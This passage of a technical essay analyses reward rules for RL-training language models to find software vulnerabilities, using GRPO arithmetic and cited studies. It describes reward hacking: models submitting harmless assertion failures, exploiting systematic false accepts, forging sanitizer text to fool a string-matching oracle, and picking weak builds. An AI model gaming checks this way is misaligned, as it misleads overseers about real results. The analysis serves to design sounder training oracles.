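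Other developers see less value in such repairs. jepler (2025), in *unix*, proposed running the sanitizer in the automatic tests of MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers. The sanitizer reported a pointer calculation in the interpreter's main loop when a program only created an empty list. jepler called this undefined behaviour "not interesting" and expected that changing similar code would make the interpreter larger without benefit. jepler was considering the drawbacks of repairs and didn't discuss attackers, so this is only an indirect objection to the warnings' security value. In a MicroPython task with this check enabled, a model could earn reward with the two-character program `[]`.

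Tool vendors and the Linux developers also treat some checks differently from others. Code Intelligence scores the severity of most entries in its list of findings but leaves the score for "Undefined Behavior" blank. The Linux kernel has separate build options for array bounds, shifts, alignment and several other checks. Integer wrap-around has its own option, which ignores common overflow patterns.

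### Three policies

**Excluding UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer** is the simplest policy. It stops rewarding the display version, the MicroPython warning and all the noise from optional checks. It still rewards the allocation version when the input reaches the memory error, because AddressSanitizer reports that error by itself. The main loss is overflows between fields of a structure, which only the array check is likely to report. The policy also loses every task whose reference report comes from the excluded tool, unless someone finds an input that makes the bug cause an error another tool reports.

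**Allowing selected checks** recovers the structure overflows. Array bounds is the obvious check to allow, because it fails when the program is about to use an index outside the array. Signed overflow is a harder choice, because allowing it rewards the display version, but excluding it means the allocation version earns reward only when AddressSanitizer is also running. Someone also has to maintain the list of allowed checks for each project, because a check that is informative in one code base may fail on every input in another.

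**Rewarding a warning only when a memory error follows** distinguishes the two versions of input E and encourages the model to find out what an overflow does. It requires either a second run or a single run with both non-fatal warnings and AddressSanitizer. The policy gives no reward for endless loops, overflows between structure fields, or bad comparisons that let an attacker past a check without damaging memory. It also gives no reward to a model that finds the multiplication in the allocation version but supplies only one row of data.

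For most tasks we would start with the last policy and add the array check for writes, after confirming that the project's valid sample files don't trigger it. A signed overflow that an engineer has traced to an allocation size or an index can earn the same small partial reward as an unproven assertion failure. The optional checks should earn nothing by themselves, even where the project makes them fatal, because a model can trigger many of them with a valid file.

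## What a model learns when these reports are paid

Rewarding a harmless assertion failure during training makes the model more likely to produce another one, whereas a maintainer who receives the same failure can just close the report. The size of the increase depends on the rewards for the model's other attempts at the task, so we have to judge a reward rule on groups of rollouts rather than on single crashes.

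### How GRPO scores a group

A common training method for these tasks is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts one task several times, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the group advantage of rollout *i* is

advantage*ᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

Training makes a rollout's text and tool calls more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6 models with GRPO in groups of 16 rollouts, and cybersecurity made up 4% of the tasks.

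In the basic method, every step in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model reads the parser carefully, trips an assertion and stops, a positive advantage reinforces both the careful reading and the decision to stop.

### One group of 16

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the image parser. Two find the heap overflow with input A, six trip the assertion with input B, and eight fail. Suppose also that the parser has the careful version of the palette code, so the assertion failure is harmless. The overflow always earns 1 and a failed attempt earns 0.

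| Reward for B | Group mean | Each overflow | Each assertion failure | Each failed attempt | All overflows together | All assertion failures together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 | +1.75 | −0.75 |

When every crash earns a reward of 1, training reinforces each assertion failure as much as each overflow, but assertion failures are three times as common. When assertion failures earn nothing, training discourages them as much as failed attempts, and it reinforces each overflow more strongly because the overflow's reward is further above the group average.

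A reward of 0.2 for B happens to equal the group mean, so training neither encourages nor discourages the assertion failures. In general, if *a* rollouts find the overflow and *b* trip the assertion, a partial reward *p* reinforces the assertion failures only when

*p* > *a* / (*G* − *b*)

Here the threshold is 2 / 10 = 0.2. With only one overflow in the group it would be 0.1.

On a harder target, six rollouts might trip an assertion while the other ten fail. The threshold is then zero, so any partial reward reinforces the assertion failures. With a partial reward of 0.2, the group mean is 0.075, so each assertion failure gets an advantage of +0.125 and each failed attempt gets −0.075. Partial credit therefore reinforces noise on the targets where real bugs are hardest to find, which complicates our earlier suggestion of a small partial reward for unproven assertion failures.

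Without the partial reward, all 16 rollouts on the hard target would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. Xiaomi filters out groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, because they produce no useful update. A partial reward keeps such a group in training, and the model learns only about the assertion from it.

Partial credit for a correct but incomplete analysis has the same problem. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) trains a model to judge whether code is vulnerable, and weights the verdict at 0.6 and supporting work, such as naming the type of weakness, at 0.4. A correct verdict alone therefore always scores higher than a wrong one with perfect support. But if every rollout in a group gets the verdict wrong, the supporting work alone determines which rollouts training reinforces.

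This may be what the designer wants. An assertion can fail close to a real memory error, and a model that has learned to reach it may be nearer to the overflow than one that can't get past the file header. *Mastermind* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a planner on 260 CyberGym tasks, lists a debugging strategy that treats assertions and sanitizer output as clues to the vulnerable path. A model can use an assertion failure this way even if the failure earns no reward, because a rollout that goes on to find the overflow receives full reward.

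### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this standard deviation as √((*k*/*N*)(1 − *k*/*N*)) when rewards are 0 or 1 and *k* of *N* rollouts succeed. If successes earn *p* instead of 1, the standard deviation is *p* times as large.

On the hard target, this division removes the effect of the discount. Six assertion failures rewarded at 0.2 each have an advantage of +0.125 before the division. The group's standard deviation is 0.097, so each ends up with +1.29. If they earned the full reward of 1, the advantage would be +0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484, which again gives +1.29. Cutting the partial reward to 0.05 would also leave it at +1.29. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two rollouts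 the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. In a larger group with only two reward levels, the result depends on how many rollouts reached each level, not how far apart the levels are.

The effect can also reverse the balance between overflows and assertion failures. Suppose that one training step includes the original group and the hard one, with B earning 0.2 in both:

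| | Two overflows, original target | Six assertion failures, hard target |
|---|---|---|
| Total advantage, mean subtracted only | +1.6 | +0.75 |
| Total advantage, also divided by the standard deviation | +5.06 | +7.75 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a group splitting seven to one has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the group's advantages compared with those of an evenly split group. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO therefore weights each unit of improvement in the success rate equally, whereas GRPO gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest tasks.

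The division can help bug-finding because it also amplifies a rare success. If one rollout in 16 finds an overflow and the rest earn nothing, the division raises that rollout's advantage from +0.94 to +3.87. But it amplifies a rare false accept just as much. Where a rule gives partial credit, we would leave the division out and set the size of the partial reward explicitly. A partial reward never reinforces the assertion failures on its own if it is no larger than the share of rollouts that find a real memory error, since the threshold *a* / (*G* − *b*) is at least *a* / *G*. On a target that the model has never solved, that share is zero, so the partial reward would be zero too.

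### The easiest bug can absorb the reward

Brumley argues that a reward for any crash stops a model from learning more once it has found the easiest vulnerability in a program. Real programs usually contain several vulnerabilities, and if each earns the same reward, nothing pushes the model toward the harder ones, so it returns the same easy bug on every attempt. He says he sees this in every leading model. He presents this as experience, not a measured result, and his firm sells an alternative, but the arithmetic of GRPO supports his argument.

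If 15 rollouts find the easy bug, one finds the hard bug, and every bug earns a reward of 1, then all 16 rollouts have an advantage of zero. The rollout that found the hard bug gets no reinforcement, and a filter like Xiaomi's would discard the group.

The path to that point matters too. We can follow it with a very simple model of training that has three possible outcomes (overflow, assertion failure and failed attempt), adjusts one score for each, and always moves in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Starting from the shares in the worked group, with every crash earning 1, the shares change like this:

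| Rollouts that earn reward | Find the overflow | Trip the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 14.0% | 61.0% |
| 95% | 9.3% | 85.8% |
| 99% | 4.8% | 94.2% |

Rollouts that find the overflow become slightly more common at first, while there are still many failed attempts to replace. Then assertion failures start to replace the overflow finds too. The reward curve alone would suggest a nearly perfect bug-finder, but the model finds the overflow less than half as often as it did before training. If assertion failures earned no reward, the same calculation would end with nearly every rollout finding the overflow.

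The calculation assumes that the model learns three separate scores and that a rollout submits one input. In a real model, practice at building valid headers helps with both bugs, so overflow finds could keep rising for longer than the table suggests.

Brumley's examples concern real vulnerabilities, where the harm is lost variety. Assertion failures and leaks make the problem worse because, as with input C, they are often easier to trigger than any memory error in the same program.

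Building tasks with exactly one bug would avoid the problem if anyone could do it reliably. DARPA spent $60 million on its Cyber Grand Challenge, by Brumley's account, and half of the hand-made programs still contained unknown vulnerabilities. In the later AI Cyber Challenge, competitors found 18 unintended vulnerabilities. Another option is to tell the model which function contains the bug, but that removes most of the search that the task was supposed to teach. Brumley prefers to ask for all the bugs in a program, which changes the acceptance rule.

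Even when a model is given a description of a bug, it often triggers a different one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined one complete run in which the model GLM-5.3 received a description of each vulnerability. Of the 1,435 final inputs that crashed the vulnerable program, their procedure classified 213 as triggering a different bug, and 89 of these still passed the differential test. In one task, the described bug was in a font library's code for substitution tables, but the model's input contained no such table and crashed a separate parser for compact fonts. The input passed because the repaired version happened to fix the parser bug too.

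During the run, the model could test its inputs only on the vulnerable program. The submission tool returned that program's output, which could have hinted that an input had triggered the wrong bug, but it didn't return results from the repaired version. Ding and Wu don't show that the other defects were easier to find. A language model also made many of the judgements without independent validation.

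### Random mistakes and repeatable mistakes

Several studies suggest that this kind of training works well despite a faulty check, but they mostly assume that the faults are random. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues (2026), who flipped rewards at random, drew new errors on each pass through the data, and saw little damage at error rates up to 15%. Random false accepts reward different failed attempts at different times, so their effects largely cancel out over many steps, while the correct rewards keep pushing the model in the same direction.

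Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the model submits. They chose long sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check the answer exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to the check and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. The main runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and two other variants gave similar results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

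| Error added to the check | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |

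Before training, the two models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly. Random errors mostly slowed training. When the check accepted near misses, the models improved and then stopped, because after about 50 steps almost every rollout earned reward and rewards within each group barely differed. Rewarding "python" destroyed the models' ability to answer correctly. They learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result.

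Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words by the behaviour that comes with each. A model can write "Certainly" and then solve the sum properly. To predict the outcome, they compute a pattern's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that rollouts with the pattern would have under a perfect check. Patterns that were common before training tended to cause a collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive.

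In our group of 16, a perfect check would reward only the two overflows, so the assertion failures have a conditional advantage of −0.125 before any division. They make up 37.5% of the rollouts, whereas the three-word phrases in the study appeared in 5% to 15% of untrained outputs. By analogy, the assertion failures are closer to "python" than to "Certainly", at least if each rollout submits one input and the model stops once it has a crash. If a rollout could submit several inputs, the model could trip the assertion and then find the overflow, and we would expect a plateau instead.

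Crash noise resembles the systematic errors because it is repeatable. The same file trips the same assertion every time, and a false MemorySanitizer report appears on every run of the same build. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" error occur only half the time its condition was met, the models no longer exploited it. When it occurred 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Most crash reports appear every time their condition is met, although the occasional leak report depends on an old pointer left on the stack.

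A low error rate at the start is little reassurance. The study also tried a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version but gave worse results. Rad and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Egashira and colleagues, predict that when errors are random, learning succeeds whenever a check accepts a larger share of correct attempts than of wrong ones. The naive crash oracle meets this condition in our group, since it accepts both overflows and 6 of the other 14 attempts (43%). But that 43% rises as the model learns to trip the assertion more often.

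An accurate but slow check can help even if it runs only occasionally. In the experiments, running a perfect check on one step in ten removed most of the damage in the plateau cases, but preventing the collapse required checking half the steps. For bug-finding, the slow check might be a rebuild without assertions or a dependency rebuild, though neither is perfect.

### A result that points the other way

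Zhang found that repeatable false accepts did almost no harm in a more realistic setting. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 short Python tasks, using either the tasks' original tests, about three per task, or a much larger set of about a hundred per task. The original tests accept some wrong programs, and accept them every time. After 400 steps with five random seeds, the main model scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks when trained with the larger set, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. Two other small models gave compatible results.

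The weak tests did reward bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 false accepts from the main model and judged about 48% to be plainly wrong programs. But their share of the rollouts was already at its long-run level when training started and didn't grow. In the largest category, 55 cases were all different wrong programs, with no sign of a deliberate trick.

We think that the two studies disagree because only one of them offered the model a trick that worked everywhere. Writing "python" earned reward on every sum, whereas each wrong program in Zhang's experiment fitted a single task, so there was little to learn from one task that would help on the next. Crash reports include both kinds:

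- Sending a damaged file is a general method for collecting leak reports, because missing frees on error paths are common across C projects.
- Sending any valid compressed file collects false MemorySanitizer reports from every project with the same uninstrumented library.
- The assertion in `read_palette` or the mistake in one harness is specific to one project. A model may learn it if training returns to that project often, but it won't help elsewhere.

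If this explanation is right, an engineer with limited time should first remove the noise that transfers between projects. Neither study tested the explanation. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained briefly. Egashira and colleagues saw the same broad pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model, but only on arithmetic.

### What cyber training has shown so far

There seems to be no published controlled experiment on these report types. It would train the same model twice on the same programs, with and without reward for assertion failures, leaks, false MemorySanitizer reports or undefined-behaviour warnings, and count the real vulnerabilities each version finds. The evidence from cyber tasks is indirect.

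Xiaomi says triggering a crash is not the hard part of its training tasks, because complex C and C++ projects have dozens of reachable crash paths. It therefore required a specific report type and location. It reports no comparison with a looser rule. The reward-hacking examples it tabulates all come from code-repair tasks, where models looked up the published fix instead of working it out.

The run that Ding and Wu studied gives a rough idea of how often a recent model submits this noise when it has a target. Only 15 of the 1,435 crashing inputs, about 1%, produced no valid sanitizer report, and most of these were assertion failures or out-of-memory events. Ten of the 15 passed the differential test, so that test doesn't reliably filter them out. The low share is mildly reassuring, but the model knew what to look for, and the share could be much higher if it were asked to find any crash.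 The share also wouldn't include noise that comes with a valid-looking sanitizer report.

The closest controlled result is for a different skill, gaining administrator rights on Linux machines. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained models to do this under four reward rules, from the same starting point. After 1,000 training steps, adding a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered success from 83% to 75% in one pair of rules and from 87% to 79% in the other. Agents trained with the bonus often tried familiar exploits before looking at the machine. Like a count of crashes, the bonus looked like a reasonable measure but was easier to improve than the real goal.

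### What a narrow rule teaches a model to ignore

Rewarding only a few report types, such as heap overflows and uses of freed memory, removes most of the noise, but the model then gets no reward for finding real bugs of other types.

Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, two find the overflow, three find the truncated picture that exposes another user's pixels, and eleven fail. If the overflow gets a reward of 1 and information leaks get 0, each of the three rollouts that found the leak has an advantage of −0.125, the same as the eleven failures. Training then discourages checking whether the parser uses the decompression library's return value, which is the step that found the leak. If leaks also got a reward of 1, each of the three would have an advantage of +0.69.

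On a program whose only bug is an information leak, every rollout earns 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

Egashira and colleagues found that repeatable false rejects often do little harm, as the last row of their table shows, because the models gave the same correct answers in a format that wasn't rejected. When an extreme version of the check rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. But Egashira and colleagues also note that if a check rejects everything from one area, the model can't improve in that area.

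Refusing to reward a type of report does less harm when the model can still earn reward from the same bug in another way. In the allocation version of input E, a rule that ignores undefined-behaviour warnings does little harm, because the model can add a second row of pixels and earn reward for the heap overflow that follows. In the careless version of the palette code, the model has no other way to earn reward unless the oracle reruns the input without assertions, so refusing all assertion failures teaches the model to ignore the bug.

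Logic errors are the hardest bugs to include in the reward. A parser that accepts a forged signature, or a server that shows a file to the wrong user, runs normally and exits with status 0. No sanitizer reports anything, so neither a broad nor a narrow crash rule can reward the discovery. A model trained only on crashes may still find such bugs because it gets better at reading code in general, or it may learn to skip code that doesn't handle raw memory. The studies above don't show which of these happens.

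### Reward hacking or a loose instruction?

Brumley says that a model that keeps returning the easiest crash is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term for getting high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. Reporting a harmless assertion failure fits that definition if the designer wanted vulnerabilities. Egashira and colleagues also treat failures caused by systematic false accepts as a special case of reward hacking.

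The objection to calling this hacking is that the model may have followed its instructions. If the prompt is "make this program crash", an input that trips an assertion is a correct answer, even if the designer wanted memory corruption but didn't say so. Zhang similarly distinguishes models that tamper with a test from models that write a wrong program in good faith and pass because the test is weak. Calling input F hacking is especially unfair, because the model may have no way of knowing that the harness calls the library in the wrong order.

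The disagreement depends on what the model knew about the task and what it did despite knowing it. An experiment could therefore change only the prompt and keep the oracle fixed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) has a suitable set of prompts for coding tasks. The set includes a request to hack whenever possible, a prompt with the line "Your only goal is for your solution to pass the grading script successfully", a neutral prompt that only describes the possible hacks, and two stricter prompts that forbid them. For the image parser, the strict prompt could exclude debug assertion failures unless the release build also misbehaves.

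If the model stops submitting assertion failures under the strict prompt, the original instruction was too loose. If it continues even though it could easily have checked the release build, "reward hacking" is a fair description. The evidence would be stronger if a transcript showed the model noting that the assertion is missing from the release build and submitting the input anyway. An audit of rollouts could look for such notes.

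The label doesn't change the group advantage, but it could affect what else the model learns. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found that training models on minor reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. Zhang notes that ordinary false accepts don't involve the cheating that seems to drive such results, but did not test this.

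We would call it compliance when a model submits an assertion failure in response to a prompt that asks for any crash. We would keep "reward hacking" for cases where the prompt rules out assertion failures or the model changes the build or the harness to trigger one. Correcting the prompt without correcting the oracle would be a mistake, because the model would still earn reward for submitting assertion failures after being told they don't count, and training would reinforce ignoring the instruction.

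## Choosing which reports earn reward

Every rollout in training must get a verdict. Xiaomi ran about 25,000 rollouts per training step, and 4% of its tasks were cybersecurity tasks, so a vulnerability oracle had to judge roughly 1,000 rollouts per step. An engineer can spend an afternoon on one doubtful crash, so the verdicts have to be automatic, and people can only check the tasks and the rule beforehand. The rules in use fall into six kinds, described here roughly from the loosest to the strictest.

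### Any reproducible crash

The loosest usable rule is to run the submitted input through the harness several times and give the reward if the program reliably stops abnormally. This improves on the naive crash oracle only by discarding crashes that don't recur.

The AI Cyber Challenge moved towards this rule between its two main rounds. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required a private set of sanitizers to confirm each crash. The organisers based these on AddressSanitizer, MemorySanitizer, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, the Java fuzzer Jazzer and two checkers for the Linux kernel. Each team also had to name the commit that introduced the bug and predict which sanitizer would catch it. If a different sanitizer caught the bug, the team got no points.

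A training environment could adopt this last requirement by asking the model to state the expected report type with its input. A model that tried to cause a heap overflow and triggered an undefined shift by accident would then earn no reward. The requirement is useful only if the model can't run the input first and copy the type from the output.

For the final, DARPA dropped the sanitizer requirement but excluded faults in the harness itself. The accepted crashes included libFuzzer's timeouts and out-of-memory errors, according to *Two-year Recap* by lkmidas, a member of one of the seven finalist teams.

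Cen Zhang and colleagues analysed the final in *SoK* (2026), a different paper from the sanitizer survey with the same short title. In one case they describe, a single harness for the PDF library pdfbox led to four planted timeout bugs and two planted out-of-memory bugs. After a team's system triggered one of the timeouts, it kept hitting the same one and couldn't explore the code that contained two of the other bugs. The timeouts also produced crash reports that were hard to tell apart. A model in training could get stuck in the same way, and it would earn reward each time it hit the timeout.

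The number of times each input is run matters too. One planted bug crashed the program only the second time the harness function ran. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran it once and threw away valid inputs. For a training task, the author should choose the number of repetitions to match how the deployed program runs. A crash on the second run matters in a server that handles many files in one process, but not in a command-line tool that opens one file and exits.

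In the final, each submission named the harness and the sanitizer build on which the input should run, and the organisers specified which builds were valid for each challenge. A training environment that lets the model choose the build needs the same restriction, because otherwise the model can pick a badly prepared MemorySanitizer build and earn reward with an ordinary compressed picture. But offering too few builds can hide real bugs. One signed overflow in the video decoder dav1d was visible only under UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, and only one of the seven teams handled it correctly.

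This rule's main advantage is that it can credit bugs nobody knew about. The *SoK* analysis counts 25 such vulnerabilities in 10 projects, more than the 18 in Brumley's account. But DARPA had safeguards that a training run usually lacks. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, so there was plenty to find besides harmless crashes, and people could review the submissions after the round. Without that review, the rule would accept all of inputs A to F.

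### A list of accepted report types

A stricter oracle accepts a report only if its type is on a list. ClusterFuzz applies a similar check when it flags a crash as a possible security issue. AutoPatchBench, Meta's benchmark for automatic repair of bugs found by fuzzing, covers 11 crash types. A simple list for C programs might include buffer overflows, uses of freed memory and uses of uninitialised values, and leave out assertion failures, leaks and arithmetic warnings.

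The list is easy to apply and needs no repaired build or reference report, so it works for unknown bugs. Under it, inputs B, C and E earn no reward. Input F also earns none, but only because the harness mistake happens to end in an abort. If the harness instead freed the picture before asking for its pixels, the report would be a use-after-free, which any sensible list would include.

Some labels are too broad to accept or reject as a whole. AddressSanitizer uses the label SEGV both for a null dereference and for a read from a wild address, far from any valid memory. Wang and colleagues list wild-address reads as the third most common crash type in CyberGym, at 10.8% of tasks. Ignoring all SEGV reports would miss these reads, and accepting them all would reward harmless null dereferences. The oracle therefore also has to check the address, using a threshold like Chromium's 32 kilobytes.

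A model can also forge a report if the oracle only searches text. Suppose the image parser prints the file's comment field when it rejects a picture. A model could put "ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow" in the comment, and the oracle would find it in the output. The `log_path` option makes the sanitizer write its report to a separate file, where the program's ordinary output doesn't go. The oracle should read that file and check that the exit status agrees with it.

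The harder problem is that a report type describes only what happened in one run. A debug assertion may hide a stack overflow, and a true MemorySanitizer report can have the same label and source line as a false one. A maintainer who loses some time to a crash that ClusterFuzz wrongly flagged can correct the flag, but if an oracle uses that flag as a reward, the mistake changes the model before anyone sees it.

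### The differential test

If a repaired version of the program is available, the oracle can run the input on both versions and give the reward if only the vulnerable one crashes, without interpreting the report. In CyberGym, the two versions come from OSS-Fuzz's records. OSS-Fuzz updates its projects daily and checks whether its saved inputs still cause a crash. When an input stops causing one, the repair must be among the previous day's changes. Wang and colleagues search those changes for the first commit at which the crash disappears, and build the program as it was just before and just after that commit.

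They then run the reference input on both builds and discard the task if the result doesn't hold. They use GPT-4.1 to remove tasks whose commit message has too little information about the bug or covers several fixes. They also remove near-duplicates by comparing stack traces.

If the recorded repair fixes only input A's overflow, the differential test rejects the other five inputs. The assertion, the leak, the false MemorySanitizer report, the integer overflow and the harness mistake all remain after the repair, so both builds fail in the same way.

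Xiaomi rejected this test as a reward for two reasons. First, if a repair is incomplete, a correct input can crash both builds and earn nothing. For example, the image parser's developer might add the missing length check for plain pictures but forget compressed ones. A compressed file that overflows the same buffer would then be wrongly rejected. Second, unrelated changes between the two versions can alter the verdict.

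The objection about unrelated changes is weaker for CyberGym than for an environment that compares two releases, because CyberGym isolates a single commit. But one commit can still repair two bugs, as in the font-library case that Ding and Wu describe.

CyberGym also counts an input as successful if it crashes the repaired program, whatever it does to the vulnerable one. This makes sense in a benchmark, because the crash may reveal an incomplete repair or an unknown bug, and Wang and colleagues report the two success rates separately. Using both criteria for reward would be a mistake. The other criterion accepts inputs that crash only the vulnerable program, so together they would reward every input that crashes either program, including all of B to F.

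In the same paper, people had to sort through such crashes to decide which ones counted. Wang and colleagues collected 540 inputs that crashed repaired programs and ran them on the latest versions, where 32 still caused a crash. Manual analysis reduced those to 9 distinct vulnerabilities. In a separate experiment, an agent using GPT-4.1 searched 431 projects without a description of any bug. It caused 16 crashes, among which the researchers confirmed 8 distinct vulnerabilities. The model is old and the numbers are small, so neither result predicts what a current model would submit.

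### Matching a reference report

Xiaomi's rule needs only the vulnerable build. For each recorded bug, it extracts the report type and the top project frame from the original sanitizer report. A submitted input earns reward if its report has the same type and frame. The comparison is a plain string match, so it takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time.

Xiaomi also cites repeatability when it argues against using a language model as the judge, saying that such a judge gives different verdicts on the same input between runs. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest that training tolerates random errors fairly well, which weakens this objection. Consistent errors would be worse, because if a judge always believed confident explanations, the model could learn to write them. A judge also takes far more compute than a string comparison.

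The task description comes from the same report as the check, and it specifies the type of error to cause and the function to cause it in. CyberGym's descriptions are instead commit messages reworded by a model, and Xiaomi complains that many are wrong or as vague as "buffer overflow in libxml2". Given that description, a model might find a real overflow in the library and fail because it was the wrong one. Under Xiaomi's rule, a model that triggers a different bug has clearly not followed its instructions. But naming the function removes much of the search.

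Xiaomi also gives the model the compiled harness, so the model can run the program in a debugger and see the report before submitting. This helps the model learn, but checking the type and frame no longer tests whether it can predict them.

The match is less precise when one function contains several bugs. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the network proxy shadowsocks had five distinct heap overflows in the function `json_parse_ex`. According to the *SoK* analysis, they differed only by line number, and systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one bug. Xiaomi's rule would accept any of the five as the answer to a task about one of them. A shared helper function causes a similar problem. If a project copies all its data through one routine, every overflow in a copy has the same top project frame.

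One bug can also produce several reports. Suppose the image parser normally overflows its row buffer in `read_row`, but overflows it in `flip_row` when a picture is marked as mirrored. Both overflows come from the same missing length check, yet a mirrored file fails the match. This false reject does limited harm because the description names `read_row`, so the model can remove the mirror flag and try again.

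Adding the line number to the match would separate the five shadowsocks overflows, but it would also reject inputs that reach the same bug on a neighbouring line. Running the input on a repaired build is a better way to tell them apart. If the repair covers only one of the five, an input that triggers another will still crash that build. An environment can therefore use the match as its main rule and run this differential test only where a function contains several known bugs.

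### What both tests inherit from their records

The differential test and the reference match check whether an input triggers the recorded bug. Neither checks whether that bug deserved a place in the training set. If we change the record, the noise that both tests rejected starts to earn reward:

- **The recorded bug is input C's leak.** The developer adds the missing `free`, so the repaired build exits normally and the differential test accepts the damaged file. The reference report is a leak with a particular allocation trace, and the same file matches it.
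- **The recorded bug is input D's false report.** If a maintainer silenced it by clearing the buffer, any ordinary compressed picture now passes both tests.
- **The recorded bug is input E's display version.** Once the developer has widened the pixel count, both tests accept a file that only made the parser show a wrong number.

Xiaomi takes reference reports from AddressSanitizer, MemorySanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, so its training set could include records like the last two unless someone removed them. Xiaomi says the OSS-Fuzz bugs were manually confirmed, but a maintainer may confirm that a bug is real without deciding whether an attacker could exploit it.

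The remedy is to check each reference input before training, using the methods for its report type. At ten minutes a task, CyberGym's 1,507 tasks would take about 250 hours. The tens of thousands of OSS-Fuzz bugs that Xiaomi mentions would take thousands of hours, so a large project would have to automate most of the work. A script can drop leak records, rerun assertion failures without the assertion, and discard MemorySanitizer records if the same report appears for valid sample files. People can then review the rest.

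Neither test is suitable for rewarding new bugs. The reference match has no report to compare them with. A differential test usually gives no reward because nobody has fixed the new bug, so it appears in both builds. It rewards a new bug only by accident, for example when a fix for another bug happens to cover it too. If a rollout meant to reproduce one bug triggers a more serious unknown one instead, its reward is 0 and training discourages the behavior that found it. An environment should at least save inputs that trigger unknown bugs. Once an engineer has confirmed one, it can become a new task.

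### Grading by severity

The rules described so far give every accepted crash the same reward. DARPA chose equal points for the semifinal to keep the scoring neutral between vulnerabilities. A graded rule gives a larger reward for a more serious result, which can mean a more dangerous crash or more progress towards an attack.

Crash-triage tools grade crashes. CASR, for example, sorts them into exploitable, probably exploitable and not exploitable, based partly on whether the program was reading or writing memory when it crashed. AddressSanitizer has an experimental option, `print_scariness`, that adds a numerical score to its report. An environment could use a short table of weights to turn either result into a reward.

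Such a scale encourages the model to keep working. If its first input causes a one-byte read past a buffer, it may look for another input that makes the same code write out of bounds. But the score is based on one run, and sanitizers stop at the first error, so it can miss a write that an attacker controls if a harmless-looking read comes just before it. Some reads, such as Heartbleed, are also serious in themselves, and a scale that always ranks writes above reads would undervalue them.

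ExploitBench grades progress in steps, from triggering the fault to running the attacker's own code. This separates models that a count of triggered crashes would rank equally. The last step is also hard to reach by accident. An environment can require the model to return a random string that only code running inside the target could read, and a leak report or failed assertion will not produce that string.

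The disadvantage is that the model learns to exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. A developer who wants a model for defensive bug-finding may not want to reward exploitation, and shouldn't need to, because a report's relevance depends on the fault and not on how far the attack went.

Grading reports can't replace filtering out the harmless ones, because a low weight is still a reward, and standard GRPO can cancel the discount when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Harmless reports should get a weight of zero before the rest are ranked.

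### Auditing a whole program

Brumley's alternative is to ask the model for all the bugs it can find in a program and score the list as a whole. The score uses two measures:

precision = distinct real bugs found / reports submitted

recall = distinct real bugs found / real bugs known to be in the program

Suppose the image parser contains four confirmed vulnerabilities: the row overflow, the careless palette code, the truncated picture and the allocation version of the integer overflow. The next table compares three rollouts. Its last column gives the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is a common way to combine them.

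| Submission | Precision | Recall | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vulnerability, nothing else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Two vulnerabilities and eight harmless crashes | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Three vulnerabilities and one harmless crash | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Returning only the easiest bug no longer earns the maximum reward. If 15 rollouts in a group of 16 find one of two known bugs and the last finds both, scoring by recall gives the last rollout an advantage of +0.47. Submitting many harmless crashes to the oracle doesn't work either, because each one lowers precision.

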